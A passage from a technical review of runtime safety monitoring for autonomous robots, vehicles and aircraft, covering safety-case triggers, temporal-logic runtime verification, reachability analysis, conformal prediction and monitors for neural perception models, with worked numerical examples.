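Many conditions are easy to measure, even on a robot with learned components. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Based Mobile* (2026), a set of slides, describes a warehouse robot whose ODD includes speeds up to 2 metres per second, light between 1,000 and 10,000 lux, and at most 40 robots per zone, all of which ordinary instruments can check.

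Automatic emergency braking is harder to monitor. In Ferreira and colleagues' example, the car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser measures the distance to both but cannot distinguish them, so a monitor that relies on the laser must stop the car for every object. A camera image contains the difference, but only a learned detector can pick it out. The condition to monitor is then that the detector has not missed a pedestrian, which no instrument on board can measure.

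Ferreira and colleagues conclude that engineers have to monitor the detector itself. Most researchers working on this have tried only to detect whether the model is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the hazard analysis could narrow the task to detecting dangerous errors, because many errors are harmless. They cite Dreossi and colleagues, who showed that a car's obstacle-detection errors were a threat only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles.

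The driverless shuttle, for example, needs 20 metres to stop at 36 km/h. If it fails to detect a stationary pedestrian 80 metres ahead, it has six more seconds to do so before it must brake, but at 20 metres it has none. A monitor could therefore be strict about the nearest part of the road and more lenient further away, which should reduce false alarms. When Ferreira and colleagues wrote their survey, nobody had tried this for monitors of learned components.

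### From the safety case to a trigger

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use the safety case to decide what to monitor. Before release, engineers go through its claims and evidence and ask what could happen in operation to defeat each one. They record each challenge and the evidence that would support that challenge. For each piece of this supporting evidence, they define a *monitor* (what to observe), a *criterion* (how to judge the observation) and a *trigger* (the result that counts against the safety case).

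Their worked example is the object detector of a self-driving car. The safety case claims that the detector meets a certain safety requirement. Part of the support comes from tests, which are convincing only if they cover the conditions on real roads and if the test vehicle resembles the vehicles in service. The rest comes from the way the developers designed and reviewed the software. Each of these supports can fail after release:

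| Claim at risk | Monitor | Criterion | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its requirement | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles | Rate more than 10% above the rate in testing |
| The tests cover the operating conditions | Camera images | Light levels, surfaces, colours | Images outside the test distribution |
| The test vehicle represents the real ones | Changes to sensors, processors and other parts | Whether a change may affect the software | Notice of a modification |
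| Sound development produced the software | Software version | Any change to the detector | An unapproved version is running |

Other triggers in the example are a camera that has gone more than six months without calibration and a lidar that stops sending data to the detector. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use "monitor" broadly to include both components on the car and people who read maintenance records and bug reports.

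The 10% trigger works as an early warning. In the example, the detector did much better in testing than required, so it still meets the requirement if it performs 10% worse in the fleet. But it no longer performs as well as stated in the safety case, and someone should find out why. The cause might be a different environment, a weaker component or a badly chosen trigger. If the engineers can't show that the cars are still safe enough, they may have to restrict where the cars drive, lower their speed or take them off the road.

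Counting across the fleet is necessary because misses are rare. Suppose the detector missed one pedestrian per 1,000 miles in testing. Even if that rate hasn't changed, about 26% of 1,000-mile stretches will contain two or more misses, assuming misses are independent. It takes about 400,000 miles to distinguish a 10% increase in misses from chance at two standard deviations. A thousand cars driving 100 miles a day cover that in four days, while a single car would take eleven years.

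The count of missed pedestrians also has to be accurate. A car doesn't register the pedestrians it misses, so someone has to find them another way, such as by comparing the detector's output with lidar data or reviewing recordings. These methods will find only some of the misses. If the test team found nearly all the misses in testing, the detector will appear to perform better on the road than in testing, and the trigger may never fire.

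### What each method finds and misses

The two methods find different problems. Suppose the supplier of the delivery drone's motors switches to a cheaper bearing. Monitors derived from hazards would track the drone's height and its distance from people, and would respond once it began to fall. The safety case relies on motor failure records, so analysing it would lead engineers to check whether the motors in service are still the ones in the records. That check could reveal the problem before any drone fell. Fleet records don't help, however, when a gust pushes a drone towards a balcony and it has a second to respond.

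Engineers can also use the safety-case method to find assumptions behind the hazard-based rules that need monitoring. The factory robot's 2.7-metre rule assumes that its brakes can slow it at 1.5 metres per second squared. If worn brakes deliver only half of that, the robot needs about 4.9 metres to stop, and its monitor will brake too late even if it follows the rule exactly. An engineer working through the safety case would examine the claim about braking and ask how to detect when it is no longer true.

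Neither method can find a hazard that nobody has thought of, because nobody will have derived an invariant from it or addressed it in a claim. Fleet-wide counts and incident reports offer some protection, since they can reveal a problem before anyone knows its cause.

Engineers can show that a set of monitors is sufficient only relative to what they have written down. SMOF gives the stronger guarantee, because a successful search shows that the robot cannot reach a catastrophic state in the model. But the proof depends on correct sensor readings and working interventions, and it doesn't show that 13 invariants were enough. The York method links each monitor to a part of the safety case, so an assessor can look for claims without a monitor, but whether the engineers thought of every way a claim could fail is still a matter of judgement.

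There is little evidence on how well either method works in operation. Engineers have applied SMOF to three robots, which shows that it can be used on real designs but doesn't show that it prevents accidents. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrated their method on a simplified example and left trials by independent engineers and evaluation in operation to future work. For now, a reasonable plan is to derive the rules that must take effect within seconds from the hazards, and the slower checks from the safety case.

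### What practitioners find difficult

Both methods assume that engineers can choose a meaningful quantity and a threshold for it. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) examines how this works in practice through interviews with ten people from academia and five companies, including a carmaker and a telecommunications firm. It identifies 17 difficulties, some of them about training data.

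Five interviewees had trouble defining metrics for monitoring a learned model. Models often output a confidence score, but the interviewees didn't know what score would indicate a correct answer. Heyn and colleagues recommend relating the score to measured performance before using it in a monitor.

Four people could see only the model's inputs and outputs, so they could not work out how it might fail. The reason was sometimes commercial. "Why is it a black box? That's not our choice," one said, explaining that the supplier would not disclose the details. This lack of access is a serious obstacle to monitoring a model's internal values, and better detection algorithms won't remove it.

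Computing power in a car is limited, so a monitor has to be light and fast. It can also reject correct detections, which lowers the performance of the whole system. Another complaint was that companies rely entirely on the monitor for safety because the safety standards they use give little guidance on learned models. Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor, which might allow simpler monitors. *Challenges in Specifying Safety-Critical Systems with AI-Components*, a master's thesis from the same project (Malleswaran and Dinakaran, 2022), lists different understandings of the word "runtime" among the difficulties.

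The study is small, and the companies' contact persons proposed the candidates. Five of the eight quotations in the paper's section on monitors come from a single interview. The study is good evidence that these problems occur, but it doesn't establish how common they are.

### What standards and regulators ask for

An applicant still has to choose the quantities and thresholds for EASA's three monitoring targets. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, takes a more general approach with *safety performance indicators*, which Hawkins and Ryan Conmy describe as safety metrics that a team can monitor during operation. Their own count of missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles fits that description and has the advantage of linking directly to a claim in the safety case.

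The United Nations regulation on automated driving was put to a vote on 24 June 2026 but is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the countries that are party to the agreement have six months to object. The draft, provisionally numbered 185, will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object, and it would then take effect at the end of January 2027. A parallel global technical regulation serves countries with other certification systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the United States told a January session that it intended to publish the draft of this parallel regulation for public comment.

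Both texts cover cars that drive themselves under some conditions but may hand control back to a driver, as well as more automated vehicles. Manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must also report "critical and significant occurrences" once the vehicles are in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's account of the draft, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. They must also fit safety data recorders. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, also require manufacturers to report data from vehicles in use to the approval authorities.

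These duties are closer to the York method's fleet counts than to SMOF's braking rules. The UN working group lists in-service monitoring and safety-case requirements among the existing items that need amendment or improvement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*. A separate proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would add references on safety performance indicators to the UN's guidance document, including industry documents on metrics for automated driving. This would help manufacturers choose what to count, though they would still have to justify their choices in the safety case.

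## Checking behaviour against a formal specification

One flight rule for the SwiftUAS, an experimental electric aircraft at NASA, is that it must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command. A programmer could write a check for this by hand, with a timer and a few variables. In runtime verification, engineers write the rule as a formula and a tool generates the check. The work has five steps:

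1. *Instrument the system.* Engineers give the monitor access to the data it needs, here the commands and the altitude, by adding code or by reading messages on a data bus.
2. *Collect a trace.* The trace is the recorded sequence of observations, for example one command and one altitude per second.
3. *Translate the requirement into a formula.* The formula states exactly which traces are acceptable.
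4. *Generate the monitor.* A tool turns the formula into software or into a circuit.
5. *Return a verdict.* For each moment in the trace, the monitor reports whether the requirement held from then on.

Checking behaviour against a formal specification does not require a model of the system. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* that the method therefore works on black boxes, provided the relevant actions are visible from outside. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes writing the specification as the biggest bottleneck in putting runtime verification into practice.

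### Always, eventually and until

The formulas come from *temporal logic*, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. The main ones are "always" (□), "eventually" (♢) and "until". Schirmer and colleagues write the flight rule like this:

□(takeoff → ♢[0,40] altitude ≥ 600)

The arrow means "if … then". At every moment, if there is a take-off command, then at some moment in the next 40 seconds the altitude must be at least 600 feet. The formula starts with "always" because an aircraft may take off more than once.

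"Until" expresses order. With ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and", the formula (¬B until A) ∧ (¬G until B) means that the aircraft must not reach waypoint B before A, or G before B. The aircraft must also eventually reach A and B, because "until" requires the second event to happen.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has these operators without time limits. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds limits such as [0,40].

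### What a finite trace can settle

A monitor has only the trace so far, and the system may do anything next. The monitor can safely report a violation only if every possible continuation would violate the formula, and satisfaction only if every continuation would satisfy it. Otherwise, the verdict is inconclusive.

A single reading of 11 shows that the rule "the speed is always below 10 metres per second" has been broken, but no number of readings below 10 can prove that it will always hold. A monitor can confirm the rule "the drone eventually lands" once the drone lands, but can't disprove it by waiting, because the drone might still land later.

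A monitor can never settle some formulas either way. For example, a patrol drone may be required to always eventually return to its charging station, □♢(at station). The monitor can't confirm that the drone meets this requirement, because a drone that has just returned may never do so again. It can't detect a violation either, because a drone that has been away for a month may still come back tomorrow and every day after that. Adding a time limit makes violations detectable. If the drone must never go 24 hours without a visit, a 24-hour gap is a violation whatever happens afterwards.

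Amara and colleagues proved a general result for MTL, which works by counting negations. Both "eventually" and "always" can be rewritten with "until":

- ♢a is the same as (true until a)
- □a is the same as ¬(true until ¬a)

If every "until" without a time limit lies under an odd number of negations, a monitor exists that detects every violation of the formula. If every one lies under an even number, a monitor exists that detects every satisfaction. The formula □♢a can be written as ¬(true until ¬(true until a)). Its outer "until" lies under one negation and its inner one under two, so neither guarantee applies. If the inner "until" has a time limit, only the outer one counts, and a monitor can detect every violation. The flight rule has the same form. The researchers also provide software that translates formulas with these guarantees into monitors.

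Time limits also keep the monitor small. Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL*, use a queue in which each cell holds "true", "false" or "maybe". For ♢[0,40] altitude ≥ 600, with one reading per second, the queue works as follows:

- Each new reading adds a cell marked "maybe".
- If the altitude is at least 600 feet, every "maybe" from the last 40 seconds becomes "true".
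- If it is lower, only the cell from exactly 40 seconds ago changes, and only if it still says "maybe". It becomes "false".

The queue needs 41 cells regardless of how long the flight lasts. The monitor returns "true" as soon as the aircraft reaches 600 feet, for example after 25 seconds, but it can return "false" only once the full 40 seconds have passed.

### Measuring the distance to a violation

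A true-or-false verdict treats a speed of 9.9 metres per second the same as a speed of 2. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) can also give each formula a *robustness score*, which is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For a simple condition, the score is the distance to the limit, so "speed below 10" scores 10 − v. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, give the usual rules for building up larger formulas:

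| Formula | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| not φ | The score of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two scores |
| always φ, within a time window | The smallest score of φ in the window |
| eventually φ, within a time window | The largest score of φ in the window |
| φ until ψ, within a time window | For each moment in the window, the smaller of ψ's score then and φ's lowest score up to then; the result is the largest of these values |

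Here is a five-second speed trace:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 7 | 9 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 9 |
| 10 − speed | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The score for "always below 10" is the smallest number in the bottom row, −0.5, so the drone broke the limit by half a metre per second. A more lenient rule might allow brief excesses by requiring that, at each second from 0 to 3, the speed is below 10 either then or one second later, written □[0,3]♢[0,1](v < 10). To score the inner part, ♢[0,1](v < 10), we take the larger of each pair of neighbouring values, which gives 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 1. The smallest of these is 1, so the drone satisfied this rule by a margin of 1 metre per second.

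The score is also useful during development. Schirmer and colleagues describe how Toyota uses it to search for failures in simulation. If the score for a safe-distance rule falls as the car's cruising speed rises, the search keeps raising the speed until the score turns negative.

Scores are harder to interpret when a formula mixes units. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a cart balancing a pole must keep the pole within 12 degrees of vertical and stay within 2.4 units of the centre. The score is the smaller of the two remaining margins, so calculating it means comparing degrees with units of length. A score of 1 is a thin margin for the angle but a comfortable one for the position. Engineers should therefore put the quantities on a common scale before setting an alarm at a particular score.

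### Computing with streams of values

Temporal logic in its basic form works with statements that are true or false. To check that the average speed over 30 seconds stays below a limit, some other program has to compute the average and pass on the result, and the specification does not show how. *Stream-based* languages include the computation. The best documented in aviation is RTLola, a real-time extension of an earlier language called Lola. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) lists TeSSLa and Striver as notable alternatives. In RTLola, the check takes three lines:

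```
input speed: Float64
output avg_speed @1Hz eval with speed.aggregate(over: 30s, using: avg)
trigger avg_speed > 10.0 "Average speed too high"
```

The first line declares the incoming readings. The second computes a new stream from them once per second, and the third sends a message whenever its condition is true.

A monitor can compute an average over the last 30 seconds in a fixed amount of memory, however many readings the sensor sends, by combining partial results. For each second, it stores the sum of the readings and the number of readings. Every second, it drops the oldest of the 30 pairs, adds the newest, and divides the total sum by the total count. It can compute a maximum in a similar way.

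A monitor can't compute the median of a time window from the medians of shorter intervals within it. Suppose one second brings the readings 1, 2 and 9, and the next brings 3, 4 and 5. The medians for the two seconds are 2 and 4, and the median of all six readings is 3.5. If the readings had been 2, 2, 2 and 4, 4, 4, the median for each second would have been the same, but the overall median would have been 3. The monitor therefore has to keep all the readings in the window. A guaranteed maximum sensor rate limits how many readings there can be, but that may still be more than a small onboard computer can store.

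RTLola's tools calculate the memory requirement before the flight. They can run the specification directly, compile it to software, or compile it to a design for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. One version produces code with annotations that let a checker prove the code matches the specification.

Schirmer and colleagues compare both approaches on a rule that the altimeter must show a rise over three readings within one second of a command to climb. The RTLola version has six lines and the handwritten pseudocode has 41. The pseudocode also appears to contain a mistake. At every reading it overwrites its record of whether the aircraft is climbing, but it checks that record only at the end of the second, so an aircraft that climbed promptly and then levelled off would cause a false alarm. The mistake is easy to miss, and it supports the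 researchers' argument better than the line count does.

The 2023 paper also lists reasons why engineers hesitate to use these tools. The tools were then mostly academic, and none was an industrial product. The languages kept changing, and companies were reluctant to replace monitoring code that an authority had already approved.

### Use on aircraft and robots

R2U2 (Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit) is a monitoring system first built for the SwiftUAS. It checks formulas in a version of temporal logic with finite time limits and passes the verdicts to a Bayesian network, a probabilistic model that estimates which part of the system is unhealthy. On Robonaut2, NASA's humanoid robot, R2U2 ran on an FPGA and read sensor values from the robot's control bus. Schirmer and colleagues show a workflow for running it as software on the Lunar Gateway, a planned space station near the Moon.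 There the formulas represent contracts between components, each stating what a component assumes and guarantees.

Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues developed RTLola monitors for the ARTIS family of unmanned aircraft at DLR, the German Aerospace Center (*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, 2020). They wrote a specification of hazardous situations and system failures, checked it for consistency and resource use, and automatically translated it into a monitor on an FPGA.

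A later project with Volocopter, a maker of electric multi-rotor aircraft, drew its specifications from aeronautical safety standards and the company's own requirements. According to *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), the monitor had to go through the same development process as any other safety-critical component, so every change to it was expensive. The team therefore added one translation layer for the monitor's incoming data and another for its outgoing verdicts, so that engineers could change the aircraft's data formats without changing the monitor. In the test flight, the monitor reported to the remote pilot's ground station but did not trigger any action by the aircraft, which the team left as a next step.

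These projects are good evidence that generated monitors can run on real machines within tight limits on computing power, but much weaker evidence of how many failures such monitors would catch over years of service.

FPGAs are slower than fixed chips and take time to reconfigure. Hebballi and colleagues therefore designed a fixed circuit that accepts a new formula as a short program, even after installation. It handles formulas with up to 16 true-or-false inputs, 16 operators and time limits of 256 steps. The circuit takes up 0.55 square millimetres and processes 1.25 billion observations per second, according to the synthesis results and simulations. It is meant to follow every instruction of a processor on the same chip, and at full speed 256 steps last about 0.2 microseconds. It could check the 40-second flight rule only if it took in no more than about six altitude readings per second.

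### Lost, repeated and reordered readings

We have assumed so far that the trace accurately records what happened, but real data links can make it inaccurate. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) mentions that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that lost telemetry from drones has produced false readings that forced engineers to adjust their monitors by hand.

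They consider four kinds of noise: the link may lose an observation, swap two neighbouring ones, repeat one or corrupt one. For each kind, engineers need to know which properties are immune to it and when they can still trust the verdict. The answer depends on the rule. The next table works this out for three rules, assuming that the readings carry no time stamps and that the monitor measures time by counting them:

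| Rule | Lost reading | Swapped readings | Repeated reading | Corrupted reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed always below 10 m/s | Missed violation | No effect | No effect | Missed violation or false alarm |
| Waypoint A before B | Missed violation or false alarm | Missed violation or false alarm | No effect | Missed violation or false alarm |
| 600 feet within 40 readings of take-off | Missed violation or false alarm | Missed violation or false alarm | False alarm | Missed violation or false alarm |

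A speed alarm is thus trustworthy if the link only loses readings, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the drone kept to the speed limit. But if the link loses the report that the drone reached A, a correct flight looks like a violation. Time stamps and sequence numbers would solve most problems with reordered or repeated readings, but they can't restore lost ones.

Ferguson and colleagues present EDMon, a logic for stating and comparing results about noise, rather than a new monitor. It includes an operator for what the observations so far determine regardless of the future. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), likewise treat the whole subject as reasoning from partial information. Most earlier work concerned missing events. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) adds that in a system spread over several computers, the network can change the verdict just by reordering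 messages, even when nothing has failed.

### Predicting the states a system could enter

If a monitor reports a violation only after a drone has hit a wall, the report comes too late to be useful. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* therefore considers runtime verification unsuitable for critical properties whose violation is unacceptable even if detected. Predictive monitors try to address this by checking the same formulas against predictions of the near future.

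*Reachability analysis* computes all the states the system could enter within a given time and checks whether any of them is unsafe. The system is safe over that period if the set of reachable states, R, and the set of unsafe states, Λ, have no state in common (R ∩ Λ = ∅).

Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall 22 metres away. Its sensors give its position to within 0.5 metres and its speed as 9 to 11 metres per second. In two seconds it could be anywhere from 17.5 to 22.5 metres ahead. The best estimate, 20 metres, is short of the wall, but the reachable set extends past it, so the monitor raises an alarm.

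For most real vehicles, nobody can compute the reachable set exactly, so programs compute a larger set that is certain to contain it, often made up of simple boxes. This method is conservative, since the larger set may overlap an obstacle that the vehicle could never hit.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, ran such a monitor on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Twenty times a second, the monitor had 25 milliseconds to compute where the car could go in the next second if it kept to its current command. They chose one second because the car could stop in that time from speeds up to 1.5 metres per second. The monitor first computed a rough estimate in ten steps, then kept halving the step length and recalculating while time allowed. On the car's own computer, it missed at most 0.03% of its deadlines on average.

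In simulation, the team tested three kinds of driving software with and without the monitor. When the monitor found an overlap, a slower controller designed to avoid obstacles took over. There were 36 combinations of software, speed and traffic, with five one-minute runs of each. Adding up the published collision rates gives these totals:

| Driving software | Runs with a collision, no monitor | Runs with a collision, with monitor |
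|---|---|---|
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network using camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Overall, the number of runs with a collision fell from 81 to 22. Musau and colleagues write that collisions fell for all three kinds of software, but the gap follower did worse with the monitor. All ten of its collisions with the monitor occurred at the lowest speed and with the smaller number of cars, where it had not crashed on its own. The researchers don't explain this result. They had not verified the controller that took over, so that controller may have caused the collisions, rather than the prediction. In later tests a much longer horizon eliminated all collisions, but the slower controller then drove far more of the time.

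Uncertainty makes the reachable set grow quickly. When the car's position was known exactly, raising the uncertainty in the model's parameters from zero to 45% made the set's median area about 16 times larger and cut the share of time the main controller could drive from 80% to 38%. When the car had to estimate its position from its sensors, that share fell from 77% to under 2%. The guarantee also holds only within the model, which assumed that other cars would keep their speed and direction for the next second, so it does not cover a car that swerves.

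Two other methods avoid computing every possible state during operation. Sankaranarayanan's *Predictive Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Systems* estimates the probability of entering the unsafe set. One version uses a drone's recent movements to infer how its controller is steering it, then extrapolates its path. The researchers applied it to 45 minutes of recorded flight over Colorado, predicting four and six seconds ahead. Another version infers the robot's intended destination and gave better accuracy over longer periods. However, it relies on simplified dynamics and can express only goals of the form "reach this place while avoiding that one".

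Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026), in *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, compute in advance a set of states that the system should never leave while it is healthy, so the monitor only has to check whether the current state is in that set. Their robot had to keep revisiting ten parts of a labyrinth so that its information about each stayed fresh. Computing the sets took about two minutes per part, and each check during operation took 0.3 milliseconds. When the patrol began to neglect two parts, the monitor raised an alarm before the information about them became too old. It gave no false alarms in three trials, but the evaluation centred on a failing patrol, so it is a weak test of how often a healthy patrol would trigger an alarm.

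### Setting a margin from past errors

Reachability analysis needs limits on everything uncertain, but nobody can state such limits for a learned forecast of where a car will be in five seconds. *Conformal prediction* instead calculates an error margin from the forecast's past errors. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) applies this method to formulas in signal temporal logic (STL).

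The monitor forecasts the robustness score of a safety rule over the next few seconds. Beforehand, engineers make the same forecast for n recorded situations, the *calibration set*, and compute each error as the predicted score minus the actual one. A large positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic. If δ is the share of errors that they are willing to leave uncovered, the margin C is given by this rule:

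C = the k-th smallest error, where k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

With 99 calibration errors and 95% coverage, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. Suppose that error is 0.8 metres. If the monitor forecasts that the drone will clear a wall by 1.1 metres, subtracting the margin leaves 0.3 metres, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the forecast is 0.6 metres, the result is −0.2 metres and it raises an alarm.

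The rule works because, if nothing distinguishes the next error from the 99 calibration errors, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are all ranked by size. The chance that it is among the lowest 95 is therefore 95%. This doesn't require a good forecast or any particular distribution of errors, though a poor forecast leads to a wide margin. Coverage of 95% requires at least 19 calibration errors, and coverage of 99.9% requires at least 999.

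The 95% is an average over all situations, so the forecast could be right on every empty road, wrong at most junctions, and still meet it. It also applies to each forecast rather than to a whole trip. A monitor that makes one forecast per second would average about three uncovered errors a minute.

The argument depends on the errors being *exchangeable*, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. Errors in successive forecasts on one drive are not exchangeable, because an error at one moment makes a similar error likely at the next. Lin and colleagues dealt with this in their calibration data by taking only one sample from each recorded run. A change in conditions, or *distribution shift*, is a more serious problem. If the calibration errors were spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre, the margin would be about 0.95 metres. If strong wind then doubled every error, the errors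 would be spread between 0 and 2 metres, and the margin would cover fewer than half of them while the monitor still reported 95%.

### Keeping the margin honest in new conditions

One remedy, *robust* conformal prediction, widens the margin in advance to allow for a limited shift. Lin and colleagues found that the shifts in their tests were far larger than this method permits. They use *adaptive* conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 and which corrects the margin during operation. Once the future that the monitor forecast has arrived, it compares the forecast with what happened and adjusts the setting δₜ that determines the margin:

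δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 for a miss (an error that exceeds the margin) and 0 otherwise, δ is the target miss rate, and γ controls how fast δₜ adjusts. With the paper's values of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes balance one miss, so in the long run about 10% of errors exceed the margin, whatever the conditions.

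The guaranteed coverage can take many steps to approach its long-run level. The paper's formula guarantees average coverage of at least 1 − δ − (δ + γ)/(Tγ) after T steps. That is 79.5% for 200 steps, the longest run in one of the tests, and it takes 2,100 steps to reach 89%. Misses can also cluster in the first minutes after conditions change, when a warning may matter most, without violating the guarantee.

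Wider margins cause more false alarms, so the researchers added *incremental learning*. The monitor saves the situations it forecast badly, and the software groups them and trains an additional forecasting model for each group. During operation, the monitor picks the model that best fits the car's recent movements.

They tested the combination on two simulated cars, with forecasts five steps ahead. One drove through corridors while its lidar lost five of its 21 rays or returned noisy distances. The other had learned to race with one other car on the track and now met up to five. In the table, the first number is *recall*, the share of real violations that the monitor predicted, and the second is *precision*, the share of alarms that were correct:

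| Method | Five lidar rays missing | Noisy lidar | Five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without a margin | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Conformal | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Robust conformal | 0.45 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.71 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive conformal with learning | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

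The full method predicted at least 94% of violations in all three settings, on average almost the full five steps ahead. When rays were missing, the adaptive margin alone was no better than the ordinary one, and nearly all the improvement came from the new forecasting models. Training these models requires examples of the new conditions, and the researchers acknowledge that it can be resource-intensive. On the crowded track, about four in ten alarms were still false.

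Lin and colleagues also question the usual practice of raising an alarm whenever an input is out-of-distribution. They changed the gravity, pole length and pole mass in the cart-and-pole simulation. In many cases the cart's movements differed greatly from those in training, but it still kept the pole up and the robustness score stayed high.

Their own monitor received the exact position of the car and every obstacle, even when the car's controller had to steer with a damaged lidar. This gave it a large advantage over any monitor on a real road, which would depend on sensors and perception software, as the controller does.

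## Detecting when a perception model cannot be trusted

A monitor can check a speed limit because the vehicle measures its own speed, but it has no measurement of what is really in front of a camera and no formula for recognising it. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists the ways an object detector can fail: it can miss an object, report one that doesn't exist, or get an object's class or size wrong. A monitor can't observe these errors directly, so it has to rely on indirect signs.

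| Family | What it reads | Warning sign | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-condition rules | Other sensors | A value outside a written limit | Conditions no sensor measures; errors on ordinary images |
| Input statistics | The image | Unusual light, colour or texture | Unfamiliar objects in ordinary light; errors on ordinary images |
| Feature methods | Values inside the network | Values unlike those in training | Errors on images with ordinary-looking features |
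| Confidence scores | The network's output | A low score | Confident errors |
| Uncertainty estimates | Several predictions for one image | Disagreement | Errors common to all the predictions |
| Consistency checks | Several frames, sensors or tasks | A contradiction | Errors that persist or affect both sources |

It isn't clear which family works best. Ferreira and colleagues found conflicting results in the literature, and several methods that had done well in their original papers did poorly in an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers.

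### Checking the conditions and the image

The rule check that Dario and colleagues built for their runway detector uses the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite navigation and motion sensors can supply. It compares six quantities with their limits and rejects the image if any is outside. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a roll of at most 10 degrees either way. Fog over the runway changes none of the six quantities, so the check would accept the image.

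The input monitor reduces each image to four numbers: brightness, saturation (how strong the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. Engineers first fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to each number's values in the training images. The monitor rejects images with values at the extremes of these curves. For example, if the curve for brightness is 6x(1 − x), the share of training images darker than x is 3x² − 2x³, which reaches 1% at x = 0.059. A monitor that cuts off 1% at each end would therefore accept brightness from 0.059 to 0.941.

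A monitor with four such checks will reject between 2% and 8% of ordinary images, depending on how often the same image fails more than one check. It can catch fog, which removes edges and washes out colours, but it can miss a deer on the runway at noon, which barely changes any of the four measured values.

An autoencoder is more likely to detect that the deer is unfamiliar. This network learns to compress and rebuild its training images, and it tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. The monitor raises an alarm when the rebuilt image differs too much from the original. However, two networks trained on the same images may learn different features, so the autoencoder may rebuild an image well even when the detector gets it wrong.

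### Comparing internal values with training

A neural network processes an image in layers of *neurons*, each of which outputs a number. Feature methods record these numbers for the training images and look for unusual values during operation.

The simplest version checks each neuron separately, for instance by rejecting values more than three standard deviations from the average. This overlooks unusual combinations. Take two neurons that both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The values (1.5, −1.5) pass both separate checks, although one neuron is high while the other is low. The *Mahalanobis distance* allows for the correlation:

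d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of values, μ is their average in training, and Σ is the matrix that describes how they vary together. The distance is 6.7 for (1.5, −1.5) and 1.5 for (1.5, 1.5), so a limit of 3 separates them. The method works best if the training values form a rounded cloud, which they may not. Another method measures the distance to the nearest training examples. It can work with a cloud of any shape, but the monitor has to store and search the examples.

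*Box abstraction* is a compromise between the two. It works as follows:

1. Engineers run the training images through the network and record the values of a chosen layer. Dario and colleagues keep only the values that led to correct detections.
2. For each class, software groups similar sets of values into clusters.
3. For each cluster, it stores the lowest and highest value of every neuron, perhaps with a small margin. These limits form a box.
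4. During operation, the monitor accepts an answer if its values lie inside any box for the predicted class.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and six correct detections of people produced the values (1, 1), (2, 1.5), (1.5, 2), (6, 5), (7, 6) and (6.5, 7). The first three form a box from 1 to 2 on both neurons. The other three form a box from 6 to 7 on the first neuron and 5 to 7 on the second. A new detection with the values (4, 4) lies outside both boxes, so the monitor rejects it. With one box around all six points, from 1 to 7 on both neurons, the monitor would have accepted it.

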